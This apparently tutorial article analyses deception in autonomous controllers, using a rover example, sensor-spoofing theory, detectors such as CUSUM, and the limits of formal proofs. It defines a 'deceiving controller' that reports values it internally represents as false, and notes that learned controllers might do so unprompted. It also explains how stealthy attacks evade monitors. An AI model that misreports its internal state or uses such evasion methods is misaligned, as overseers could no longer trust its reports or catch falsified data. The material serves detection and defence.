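# Detecting deception from a controller's internal state, and what formal verification of its authority logic guarantees

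## Authority logic, internal state and the two kinds of deception

An autonomous controller is software that operates a machine, such as an aircraft's brakes or a warehouse robot, without a person approving each action. It works in a loop. Sensors measure quantities such as distance or wheel speed, and software turns the measurements into an estimate of the situation. A set of rules determines what the controller may do given that estimate, and the resulting command goes to the actuators, which are the motors, valves and brakes that act on the world. The sensors then measure the resulting change, and the loop repeats.

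A controller's authority logic is the set of rules that decide which actions it may take and when control passes to a fallback or a person. Engineers have a practical reason to keep these rules separate from the rest of the software, because the rules mostly depend on a few yes-or-no conditions and a person or a program may be able to check every case. This is harder for estimation, which uses continuous quantities and may involve a neural network that is hard to inspect. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) recommends this division for safety-critical systems, with explicit rules for high-level decisions and neural networks only for jobs, such as vision, that rules handle badly.

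A controller's internal state is all the information it holds at a given moment. This includes its current estimates, its memory of past readings and actions, any trust score it keeps for each sensor, and its residuals, which are the differences between sensor readings and the readings its model predicted. If part of the controller is a neural network, the internal state also includes the network's activations, the numbers its units compute between input and output. The internal state does not include the world itself, so the controller's estimates can be wrong even when nobody is lying.

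On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Two people died. Daniel Jackson (2007), in the slides *why is software so hard?*, uses the accident to show how an authority rule can go wrong. The aircraft aquaplaned, so the brakes did not work, and when the pilot applied reverse thrust the software had disabled it. Reverse thrust was meant to be unavailable exactly when the aircraft was airborne, but the software had only a signal from the wheels to tell whether it was. The rule therefore depended on two conditions: the aircraft is airborne if and only if there is no wheel pulse, and reverse thrust is unavailable if and only if there is no wheel pulse. The software met the second condition, but the first failed because the aircraft was on the ground with no wheel pulse. Jackson marks the account as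 simplified and refers readers to the accident commission's report, so it is better used as an illustration than as a diagnosis.

In this account, the authority logic is the link from wheel pulse to reverse thrust, and the internal state includes the absence of a pulse. Real authority logic often exists first as prose in a manual. Rewriting the flight manual's description of the A320 braking system in a formal notation helped Peter Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, find ambiguities and gaps in the text.

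### A rover and an obstacle

A much smaller controller can be worked through by hand. A rover is at a true distance d from an obstacle, where d is a whole number from 0 to 3. Its sensor gives a reading r on the same scale. In each cycle the rover takes a reading, moves one unit closer if r is at least 2, and otherwise stays where it is. The requirement is that d never falls below 1.

The authority logic here is a single condition, r ≥ 2. If the rover starts at distance 3 with an accurate sensor, it moves when it reads 3, moves again when it reads 2, and then holds for as long as it reads 1.

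In the simplest version, the internal state is only the current reading. A rover with some memory could also keep its last reading and last action, and use them to predict the next reading. After reading 3 and issuing a move command, it would expect to read 2. If it read 3 again, the residual would be 3 − 2 = 1. The reading might be false, or the wheels might have slipped and the rover never moved.

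### Two kinds of deception

Suppose the rover also sends its distance to an operator, and that it is standing at distance 1. Four things can happen.

| Case | True distance | Reading | Distance in the internal state | Distance in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceived controller | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deceiving controller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deceived and deceiving | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

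A deceived controller is one whose inputs an adversary has falsified. The false number enters through the sensor, and the controller computes its internal state from it. A deceiving controller reports something it represents as false, so the false output originates in its internal state. A rover with three lines of code would do this only if someone programmed it to, but a learned controller might do it without being programmed to, because training can produce behaviour that nobody wrote down.

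The deceived rover and the deceiving rover look the same to the operator. Each reports 2 while standing at 1, and only the internal state distinguishes them. In the last row, the adversary has pushed the reading up to 2 and the rover reports a value different from the one it holds, but the report is true, so an operator who measured the rover's position would find nothing wrong. This is why the definition of a deceiving controller compares the report with the internal state rather than with the world. A definition based only on accuracy would classify the deceived rover as deceiving and miss the one in the last row.

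The two detection problems have little in common because a deceived controller receives a falsehood, while a deceptive controller outputs one. A deceived controller's internal state may contain no trace of the truth. The deceived rover stores a 2, as does an honest rover at distance 2. Distinguishing them requires other information in the state, such as a second sensor's reading, a memory of earlier readings, or a model of how far one move should take the rover. The detector looks for a contradiction within the controller's state, so before building one, it is worth checking whether the system guarantees that deception will produce a contradiction.

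A deceiving controller by definition represents one thing and reports another, so the information needed to detect the deception is in its internal state, but it can be hard to read. In the rover, distance is a named variable. A neural network need not have any single unit that stands for distance, so we have to infer what it represents from its activations, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained on them. The probe might detect falsehood, or only something that tended to accompany falsehood in its training examples.

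A good detector for one kind of deception can be useless for the other. A check that compares the rover's report with its internal state misses the deceived rover, because both values are 2. A check that compares the sensor reading with that of a second, accurate sensor misses the deceiving rover, because both readings are 1.

The Warsaw accident fits neither definition because there was no adversary. A detector that receives only numbers may not be able to distinguish an accident from an attack, and it may not need to for the next action. But the difference matters a lot for assurance. An engineer can estimate how often a runway is wet enough for wheels to slide, but past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks because an adversary picks the moment and the reading that do the most harm.

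### What a proof connects

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a description of a system has a stated property. An engineer writes down the system's possible states and steps in a language with an exact meaning, such as TLA+, and states the property just as exactly. A program then checks a proof or searches all the states the system can reach for a violation. Unlike a test, which samples some behaviours, a completed verification covers every behaviour, but only of the description. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system.

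Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, gave that gap an exact place in the argument. Their scheme, which Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through on an example, has three parts:

- R, the requirement, is a condition on the world that the customer wants to be true.
- S, the specification, describes what the machine does at its interface with the world.
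- W, the environment assumptions, describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. (W is for "world"; Jackson and Zave write E, for "environment".)

The claim to prove is that the requirement R follows from the assumptions W and the specification S together, written W, S ⊢ R. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, insists that this is an entailment, meaning that one can deduce R from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Any other assumption about the world that the argument needs must go into W, where people can see and dispute it.

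A machine must also be able to carry out its specification. Jackson and Zave therefore allow a specification to refer only to events and states that the machine shares with the world, to constrain only what the machine controls, and to depend only on the past. Requirements rarely meet these conditions. The rover's requirement does not, because it is about d, which the rover cannot access.

Their example is the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, where the main requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot count entries, because no signal reaches it when a visitor passes through. It does get a signal for each coin and for each push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. So the derivation has to go through facts about the turnstile:

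1. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. Entries therefore never exceed pushes.
2. Visitors cannot push a locked barrier, so the software can prevent a push by locking it in time.
3. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push. The software therefore has 760 milliseconds in which to lock.

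The specification is then to keep pushes from exceeding coins by locking the barrier within 760 milliseconds of visitors using up their credit. The requirement follows because entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins. Jackson and Zave concede that their steps are too informal to be a proof, but they identify the facts a proof would need.

Jackson and Zave define a coin event as the insertion of a valid coin, and they treat it as shared, so the event in the slot and the event in the software are the same event. But if a visitor drops in a metal washer and the slot registers it as a coin, the software unlocks the barrier, as the specification requires, and the visitor enters without paying. The paper does not discuss fraud, but it does address the related problem of delay on the wire. If that delay mattered, Jackson and Zave would treat the wire as another part of the environment and distinguish the events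 at its two ends. An analysis of deception needs the same distinction, which is why the rover has two letters, d for the distance and r for the number that arrives.

In these terms the rover looks like this:

- R: d is always at least 1.
- S: in each cycle the rover moves one unit closer if r ≥ 2, and otherwise holds.
- W: d is at least 1 at the start; every reading equals the true distance, r = d; a move lowers d by exactly 1; nothing else changes d.

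The entailment holds because the rover moves only when r ≥ 2, and since r = d, it moves only when d ≥ 2. A move lowers d by 1, which leaves it at 1 or more, and holding leaves d unchanged. If an adversary supplies r = 2 when d = 1, the rover moves, as S requires, and d reaches 0. The proof and the authority logic are both correct, but the proof assumes r = d without establishing it, and in this case the assumption is false.

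A deceiving controller also violates W, though less obviously. Jackson points out that the line between machine and environment is relative, since for the developers of an operating system's kernel, the programs running on the same computer belong to the environment. Likewise, if authority logic supervises a learned planner and permits a move whenever the planner reports a clear path, the planner is part of the logic's environment, and W includes the assumption that the planner's reports are true, alongside its assumptions about sensors.

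Some of what a proof guarantees still holds in a hostile environment. Wayne, in *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+*, describes a controller that nudges a number between 0 and 10 into a target range of 2 to 4. Without interference, the number stays in the range once it gets there. That property fails when Wayne lets the environment set the number to anything at any time, but a narrower property still holds, which is that no step by the controller takes the number out of the range. Wayne's controller acts on the true value of the number, so the environment can change the number but never gives the controller a false value. The rover under attack is worse off, because its own step takes it to 0.

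W can also never be complete. Michael Jackson, writing on program verification, calls any formalization of the natural world inevitably imperfect. An engineer can lengthen the list of assumptions, attach evidence to each one, or redesign the system to need fewer.

### The two questions

With these terms, the two questions about an autonomous controller are as follows.

1. Is there a detector, meaning any procedure that turns internal state into an alarm or no alarm, that raises an alarm when an adversary has falsified the controller's inputs and has a tolerable false alarm rate, that is, seldom raises one when there is no deception? For a controller that may itself deceive, is there a detector that does the same when the controller reports what it represents as false? In the rover's case: when the internal state contains r = 2, does anything else in that state separate d = 2 from d = 1, and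 if the rover reports 2, can an outsider establish that it holds a 2?

2. Given a machine-checked proof that W and S entail R, what follows about the controller's behaviour in the world? Someone still has to show that the running code satisfies S and that W is true. If an adversary can make part of W false, which guarantees remain, and would a different S give better ones? In the rover's case: what can anyone promise about d when r may differ from it?

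## Deciding whether a deception could be detected at all

For some combinations of sensors and adversaries, falsified inputs leave no trace in the controller's internal state, so better software cannot help. An engineer can identify these cases without building a detector, using a description of what the controller observes and what an adversary could change.

### Two histories with the same readings

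In each cycle the controller computes its new internal state from its old one, the latest reading, its own last command and any random numbers it draws. Its next command depends on the new state. Without random numbers, if the controller starts in the same state in two histories of the world and receives the same readings, each reading leaves it in the same state in both, so it issues the same commands for as long as the readings agree. If it does draw random numbers, it draws them with the same probabilities in both histories, so its states and commands also have the same probabilities.

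When two histories leave the controller in the same internal state, a detector that uses only that state is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If one history is honest and the other is an attack, a detector that catches the attack half the time also raises a false alarm half the time in the honest history.

The rover has such a pair of histories. In the attack, an adversary adds 1 to every reading.

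| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance, honest history | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| True distance, attack | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading in both | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Command in both | move | move | hold |

The second history ends in a collision. A memory of earlier readings does not help, because after reading 3 and moving, the rover expects 2 and reads 2, so every residual is zero. A neural network in place of the rover's code would not help either. Its activations would depend on the same readings, and no probe can separate two identical sets of activations. (Whether activations can reveal a deceiving controller is a matter for experiment.)

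Whether such a pair exists depends on the environment assumptions W, because W determines which histories count as honest. Suppose W states that the rover always starts at distance 3. The adversary then has to introduce the extra unit after the start, for example by making true distances 3, 2, 1, 0 read as 3, 3, 2, 1. The second 3 leaves a residual of 1. If W also states that every move lowers the distance by exactly 1, no honest history contains two 3s in a row, so a detector can raise an alarm at the second 3 without risking a false alarm. Each fault that W allows, however, gives an adversary another honest history to imitate. If W allows wheel slip, for example, an honest rover that slips on its first move also reads 3, 3, 2, 1, and it stops safely at distance 1.

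### Static, dynamic and active monitors

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, work out this argument for linear systems, in which the response to two causes together is the sum of the responses to each. They treat an attack as an unknown extra input that can push on the physical plant, on the readings, or on both. Their attacker is omniscient, meaning that it knows the system's equations and its full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. They classify monitors, their word for detectors, by the information each may use:

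- A static monitor compares the readings from a single instant with one another.
- A dynamic monitor also knows how the system evolves, so it can compare readings from different times.
- An active monitor is a dynamic monitor that also injects a test signal into the system.

A static monitor cannot detect a deception on the one-sensor rover, because any single reading is consistent with some distance. More generally, Pasqualetti and colleagues show that static monitors miss every attack that acts only on the plant, because the readings stay accurate and agree with each other. A dynamic monitor is harder to mislead and may need fewer measurements.

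Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if a normal run from some starting state would produce the same output. This is the two-histories condition, and because the system is linear, an engineer can check it by subtracting one history from the other. For the rover, the true distance in the attack minus the true distance in the honest history is −1 in every cycle. The falsification adds 1, so the difference in sensor output is always 0. Control engineers call this kind of motion zero dynamics: the state and input may change or stay constant, as the system's equations allow, but the output remains 0. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack escapes every dynamic monitor exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics. Given a list of components that an attacker might control, an engineer can therefore use linear algebra to determine whether an undetectable attack exists,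 without first choosing a detector.

The offset in the rover's readings can stay constant because a rover that starts one unit closer stays one unit closer under the same commands. In a tank cooling towards room temperature, however, two honest runs that start at different temperatures approach each other, so a constant thermometer error would not match any honest run for long. The error would have to fade at the rate the tank cools. In general, an undetectable falsification has to follow the system's own dynamics at every moment, which is hard for an attacker who knows little about the plant. Pasqualetti and colleagues nevertheless construct examples on standard models of power grids and on a model water network, where the attacker steals water from a reservoir.

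The answer also depends on where the detector is. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) characterises undetectable attacks without reference to any detection scheme, and defines them separately for two positions. A detector at the control station has the commands as sent and the readings as received, while one at the plant has the commands as received and the readings before anyone altered them. Suppose the rover's authority logic runs on a remote computer, and an adversary changes a reading of 1 to 2 on the radio link. The remote computer receives a plausible 2. A detector on board has a reading of 1 and a command to move, and if it also has a copy of the rule r ≥ 2, it can detect the mismatch.

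### Secret test signals

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a defender gains nothing by applying a test signal that the adversary cannot predict and checking whether a suspect sensor's readings respond. In a linear system the signal contributes the same amount to the output with or without the attack, so it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. An attack that was undetectable without the signal therefore stays undetectable with it, and the attacker does not need to know the signal.

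Engineers use secret signals, a technique called watermarking, to detect replay attacks, in which an adversary records normal readings and plays them back later. The attack is detectable because the recording contains the response to an old signal instead of the current one.

The rover illustrates both results. Suppose it reads 3 and then secretly decides to wait one cycle before moving. An adversary who replays the recording 3, 2, 1 supplies a 2 when the rover has not moved, which leaves a residual of 2 − 3 = −1. An adversary who adds 1 to each live reading leaves no residual. True distances 2, 2, 1, 0 become readings 3, 3, 2, 1, which is what an honest rover starting at 3 would read if it waited once. Adding 1 does not change how the live reading responds to the test signal.

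The theorem is compatible with the practice because it concerns whether any undetectable attack exists. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack, since secret signals succeed against it. A watermark is worth having against an adversary who can record and substitute readings but cannot adjust them in real time. An assurance argument should not cite it as protection against an adversary capable of real-time adjustment.

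Covert attacks are among the hardest to detect. The adversary alters the commands and edits the readings to hide the effect, which requires access to the signals and knowledge of the system. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) belongs to a line of work that modifies the signals by watermarking, modulation or coding. Such a defence works only to the extent that it denies the adversary something the attack needs. If the adversary learns the code, the history observed under attack again matches the one observed without an attack.

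### How much redundancy is enough

A second sensor gives the adversary more to falsify, but how much it helps depends on what it measures. Suppose the rover also has an accurate odometer, which measures how far it has travelled. The odometer shows one unit, then two, in both the honest history and the attack. It measures changes in range but not the range itself, so the constant offset in the range reading still goes undetected, even though only one of the two sensors is false.

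Whether a deception can be detected depends on observability. A system is observable if its readings over time, together with its known commands, determine its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) calls a linear system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. The rover with a range sensor and an odometer is not 1-sparse observable, because without the range sensor its distance is unknown.

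If readings are free of noise and an adversary falsifies at most s sensors, s-sparse observability is enough to detect the falsification. The remaining sensors give correct readings, which fit only the true state. An undetected falsification would require all the readings to fit some other state, which the correct ones rule out. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove the converse for a set of measurements: if removing some s of them leaves the state undetermined, an adversary who controls those s can falsify them without being detected.

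Recovering the true state is harder, and Shoukry and Tabuada prove that it is possible if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. If it is not, there are two states that the sensors cannot distinguish once some set of 2s sensors is removed. The adversary can make half of those 2s sensors agree with one state and the other half agree with the other. The readings are the same whichever half is false, so they don't determine the true state. Pasqualetti and colleagues find the same doubling when a monitor has to identify which components are under attack.

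For range sensors that each measure the rover's distance directly, the conditions come to this:

| Number of range sensors | Most falsified sensors that a detector is sure to notice | Most falsified sensors from which the true distance is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

If two sensors read 1 and 2, at least one is wrong, but the true distance could be either. If three sensors read 1, 1 and 2, and at most one is falsified, the distance is 1. If the adversary might have falsified two, the distance could be 2. An engineer cannot tell from the readings alone how many sensors are falsified, so the limit on s belongs in W, with whatever evidence the engineer can find for it.

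*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates these conditions to error-correcting codes. A code can detect k errors if every pair of its words differs in more than k places, and correct k errors if every pair differs in more than 2k. Three range sensors produce the word 1, 1, 1 at distance 1 and 2, 2, 2 at distance 2. These words differ in three places, enough to detect two errors or correct one.

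No algorithm can recover the state once the adversary controls half the sensors or more. If four range sensors read 1, 1, 2, 2 and two may be falsified, the readings fit either distance equally well. The theorem's condition fails here because removing 2s = 4 sensors leaves none. Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation, since it covers every choice of 2s sensors to remove. With 20 sensors and up to 5 falsified, there are 184,756 ways to remove 10.

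An adversary might also falsify commands, so that the rover's record of its moves no longer matches what it did. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to this case. With up to r falsified inputs and s falsified sensors, recovery is possible exactly when the state remains recoverable after removing any 2s sensors and treating any 2r inputs as unknown. The theory is less complete for nonlinear systems. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha, 2020) gives a condition that is sufficient but not shown to be necessary. It requires more than twice as many sensors as the adversary can falsify, and estimators whose errors stay bounded when their inputs are false.

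These results all assume that attacks are sparse, which *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a review of the field, describes as affecting only a small subset of a system's components. The theorems above count falsified readings, however many devices an adversary tampers with. Three satellite-navigation receivers on one roof provide triple redundancy against independent breakdowns. But if one false radio signal reaches all three, they report the same false position, so s is 3 out of 3 and their agreement is worthless as evidence. Sensors that share a power supply, a data bus or a software library may have the same weakness.

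Most of the theorems also assume that the adversary controls a fixed set of sensors. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues argue that this is realistic when reaching another component takes much longer than the system takes to respond. That seems fair for an adversary who has to open a housing, but less so for one who already has access to the network that every sensor uses.

### The ceiling when readings are noisy

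Sensor readings contain noise even when nobody interferes. Pasqualetti and colleagues observe that an attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and that noise can also hide attacks that would otherwise be detectable. Mishra and colleagues give an example in which an adversary can falsify one of three sensors. Without noise, the other two sensors agree exactly, which identifies the false one. When there is noise, no two readings agree exactly, so a difference alone is not proof of an attack. Their method searches for a pair of sensors whose readings are consistent over a long enough period. It guarantees an accurate estimate of the system's state, but may not detect an attack too weak to make that estimate worse.

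If the noise has a known maximum, the falsification an adversary can hide is limited too. For example, honest readings from two range sensors, each accurate to within 10 cm, can differ by up to 20 cm, so a detector that never raises a false alarm has to accept differences that large. If the honest sensor reads 10 cm too far, the adversary can make the other read 30 cm too far without being detected. Lee and colleagues derive general limits of this kind, in which both the undetected falsification and the resulting error in the estimate are at most a fixed multiple of the noise.

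When noise has no firm maximum, detection becomes a matter of probability. Let P be the distribution of the controller's observations in honest operation, and Q their distribution under a particular attack. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observations. The observations that set off an alarm are one such set, so for every detector:

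probability of detection ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance between P and Q

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) derives this limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible test between two distributions. The two-histories argument is the special case in which P and Q are identical, so the distance between them is zero.

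Total variation is hard to compute for a long series of readings, so researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over attacked observations, of the logarithm of the ratio of each observation's probability under Q to its probability under P. It is easier to compute because the contributions of successive readings add up. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is measured in nats (using natural logarithms).

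Suppose the divergence over the whole record is 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(0.02/2), or 0.1, so no detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch the attack more than 11% of the time. Khazraei and colleagues use a different inequality, √(1 − e^−KL), which here gives a distance of 0.14 and a ceiling of 15%. Both limits are valid, so the lower one applies. Theirs is more useful for large divergences, because Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the detection rate once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

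The ceiling can be well above what a detector achieves. Suppose a rover is parked at a known distance from an obstacle, and its range sensor has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An adversary adds 2 cm to one reading. For normal distributions with equal spread, the divergence is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, or 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats. The best detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches this 1.7% of the time. If the adversary adds 2 cm to every reading and the noise is independent between readings, the best detector with the same false alarm rate catches the attack 37% of the time after 100 readings and 95% after 400.

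Waiting longer therefore helps the defender only if the divergence keeps growing. Some earlier definitions of a stealthy attack limited the average divergence per step. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, Khazraei and Pajic (2023) object that a defender who waits long enough can detect such an attack. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, at any time after it begins, no detector's detection probability exceeds its false alarm rate by more than ε. An attack with a total divergence of 0.02 nats meets this definition with ε = 0.1, however long the record.

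One might expect an attack so faint to be harmless. Khazraei and Pajic prove that for some systems it is not, and that an attack can be ε-stealthy for an arbitrarily small ε while the plant ends up arbitrarily far from where it should be. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The adversary can falsify every sensor.
- The adversary knows the plant's equations, its true state and the controller's commands.
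- The plant and the sensors are noisy.
- Under control, the system quickly forgets its starting point, so that two runs with different starts and the same disturbances converge.
- Without feedback the plant is unstable, so that two runs with almost the same start and the same inputs can drift apart without limit.

A drone or a balancing robot could meet the last two conditions. The false readings describe a plant that starts in a very slightly different state from the real one. The controller stabilises the plant in the readings, so its behaviour converges to that of a run without deception. Meanwhile, the real plant receives commands meant for a different state and drifts away. Good control helps the deception because it makes the false readings look normal sooner.

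This theorem does not cover the rover, because an error in the rover's position persists without growing. The rover example also had no noise, and Khazraei and Pajic state that their guarantee of stealth fails in a noiseless system, because any small change to a reading could in principle be detected. The two results are consistent because Khazraei and Pajic's detector has honest readings from before the attack, which determine what later readings must be when there is no noise. The rover example had no earlier honest readings, since the adversary was present from the first reading.

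Khazraei and colleagues extend the analysis to controllers that use a neural network to extract position from camera images, and find them similarly vulnerable if the plant and controller meet certain smoothness conditions. The risk is greater when the uncontrolled plant diverges faster and when the controlled one settles faster. An adversary with an accurate estimate of the plant's state can come close to perfect stealth. Without that estimate, the adversary's stealth depends on how well the system performs in normal operation and decreases as the damage grows, although this handicap disappears for linear plants. The false images also have to show a consistent scene from the wrong position. Khazraei and colleagues think physical spoofing may not achieve this, in which case the adversary would have to compromise the camera's firmware, its driver or its connection to the controller.

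Detectors are still useful against attacks that leave enough of a trace. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) pursues algorithms with guarantees that hold after a finite number of observations, and such guarantees are possible for these attacks. It therefore makes sense to choose a threshold and measure detection rates for them. For other attacks, the engineer has to change the system or limit what it may do.

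### What changes the answer

Every result above takes as given which readings an adversary can falsify, and by how much. A designer has some control over both.

Independent sensors help when a single attack cannot falsify them all and the unaffected ones still determine the quantity being falsified. In *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, Pajic lists new kinds of sensing among the ways to make a system resilient. In one of his examples, an attacker uses sound to disturb a drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes, and the drone can estimate its motion from satellite navigation, a compass and rotor speeds instead. But sensors that use different technologies do not always meet these conditions. Pajic also reports attacks that defeat the combination of a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A single camera image fixes a car's direction much better than its distance,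 so false laser points in the right direction can agree with the image. Like the rover's odometer, the camera leaves undetermined the quantity that the adversary falsifies.

Authentication attaches a cryptographic code to each reading so that the controller can tell whether anyone has altered it in transit. If the adversary cannot forge the code, that sensor no longer counts among those that might be false. Even occasional authentication can help, and Pajic shows a convoy of vehicles driving with what he calls intermittent integrity guarantees. Authenticating only the rover's first reading would expose the earlier attack. The rover would read a true 2, move, expect 1, and then read a false 2. If its wheels cannot slip, the residual of 1 reveals the attack. However, authentication protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. A false echo that enters the sensor yields a false reading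 with a valid code, and Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that information security methods also fail against insiders and attacks on the physical process itself.

Whether a deception can be detected also depends on the adversary's physical reach and on the plant. Someone who can transmit only near the obstacle can't alter the rover's readings from further away, so the offset has to begin in the middle of the run, where it may be noticeable. As for the plant, Khazraei and Pajic cite earlier work on linear systems with bounded noise, which found that an adversary who controls every sensor can do serious damage unnoticed if and only if the plant is unstable. Detection may be unnecessary if physics limits the size of a falsification. When an adversary can add at most one unit to the rover's reading, the offset stays undetectable, but each reading still fixes the true distance to within one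 unit, and the authority logic can allow for that.

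## Setting and testing a detector for false sensor data

An engineer builds a detector in five steps: predict the next reading, subtract the prediction from the reading that arrives, choose a test to run on these residuals, set the test's threshold, and decide what an alarm does. Unfalsified data is enough to set the threshold, but how well the detector works depends on the attacks it will face, and the attacker may know all five steps.

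### One reading at a time

The parked rover's range sensor has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the predicted reading is the rover's known distance from the obstacle. If the sensor data has not been falsified, the residuals, measured in standard deviations, follow the standard normal distribution. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a residual is above 3 or below −3.

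Noise alone pushes a genuine reading past one of these limits with probability 0.27%. If the sensor takes ten independent readings a second, about 97 of its 36,000 readings an hour will raise a false alarm.

If an adversary adds 10 cm to every reading, the average residual rises from 0 to 1. Noise above 2 is then enough to raise an alarm. This happens in 2.3% of readings, so an alarm comes every 4.4 seconds on average, compared with every 37 seconds without the attack. Counting alarms over a few minutes would expose the bias, but a single alarm is weak evidence. Raising the threshold to 4.19 cuts false alarms to one an hour, but the first alarm under attack then takes an average of 2 minutes 20 seconds.

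The chi-squared test handles several sensors at once. If their errors are independent, it squares each residual (in standard deviations) and adds the squares. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives a formula for the threshold that produces a chosen false alarm rate A. For two sensors, the threshold is −2 ln A, so a rate of 0.27% per reading needs a threshold of 11.8. If both residuals are 2.5, their squares add up to 12.5 and raise an alarm, although neither residual would on its own.

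If the errors are correlated, the test computes z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, which describes how much they vary and how far they vary together. Suppose two range sensors drift in the same direction with temperature, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Residuals of 2 and 2 standard deviations give a z of 4.2, but residuals of 2 and −2 give 80. An adversary who falsifies one of the two sensors is likely to break the correlation, so this test can detect falsifications that a separate threshold on each sensor would miss.

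### Adding up small deviations

A test that discards each residual after checking it throws away the best evidence of a small, steady bias, which is that the residuals keep falling on the same side. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total S. After each reading it adds the residual r, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

S ← max(0, S + r − k)

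An alarm follows when S exceeds a threshold. With k = 0.5, honest residuals average 0, so the total tends to fall by 0.5 per reading and stays near zero. A bias of one standard deviation makes the total rise by 0.5 per reading instead. The table uses the same eight noise values with and without the bias:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest residual | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
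| S, honest | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual with bias | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| S, with bias | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

None of the biased residuals comes near 3, but the total reaches 4 in less than a second. Another sum, with the signs reversed, detects biases in the other direction. By a standard approximation, a threshold of about 9.3 on both sums gives one false alarm an hour, and the bias then raises an alarm after about 19 readings, or 2 seconds. The single-reading test with the same false alarm rate took 2 minutes 20 seconds.

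Murguia and Ruths use the chi-squared quantity z as the input to their CUSUM, so one sum covers several sensors and deviations in both directions. Without an attack, z averages exactly m, the number of measurements, and they prove that an allowance larger than m then keeps the sum from growing without limit. To find the threshold, they divide the range of the sum into small cells, calculate the probability of moving between cells in one step, and solve for the average time until the sum leaves the range. They simulated a chemical reactor with three measurements and an allowance just above 3. The false alarm rate was close to the target when the target was low, at 1.96% for a target of 2% and 9.0% for a target of 10%, but it was 20.4% for a target of 25%.

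### What the threshold takes for granted

All these figures depend on the residuals having a mean of zero, a known spread and no correlation from one reading to the next. Residuals from real sensors often don't meet at least one of these conditions.

SWaT is a public dataset recorded on a water-treatment testbed, with seven clean days and four days containing 36 attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) trains detectors on it but leaves out the chemical analysers, because electrochemical drift shifted their baseline by 18 standard deviations between recordings. After such a shift, a fixed threshold of 3 standard deviations would raise an alarm on almost every reading. Leaving the analysers out is reasonable, but an adversary can then falsify a chemical reading without affecting the detector's input. If the engineer keeps them and widens the threshold to allow for the drift, an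 adversary can falsify a reading by up to 18 standard deviations without raising an alarm.

Independence between readings matters most for CUSUM. Suppose the rover's sensor errors last a full second, so that ten successive readings share the same error. An error beyond about 1.43 standard deviations then pushes one of the two sums past 9.3, which happens in 15% of seconds. The detector raises more than 500 false alarms an hour instead of the intended one. The single-reading test is affected much less, because its false alarms come in bursts but still cover the same fraction of readings.

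Counting false alarms on real honest data is therefore a useful check on the calculated rate, though it takes a long time if the target rate is low. If a detector raises no alarm in 30,000 hours of honest data, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 hours. A single rover would need almost three and a half years to collect that much data, while a hundred rovers would need under two weeks, provided that those weeks included the weather and surfaces the rovers will meet later.

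### How many alarms are real

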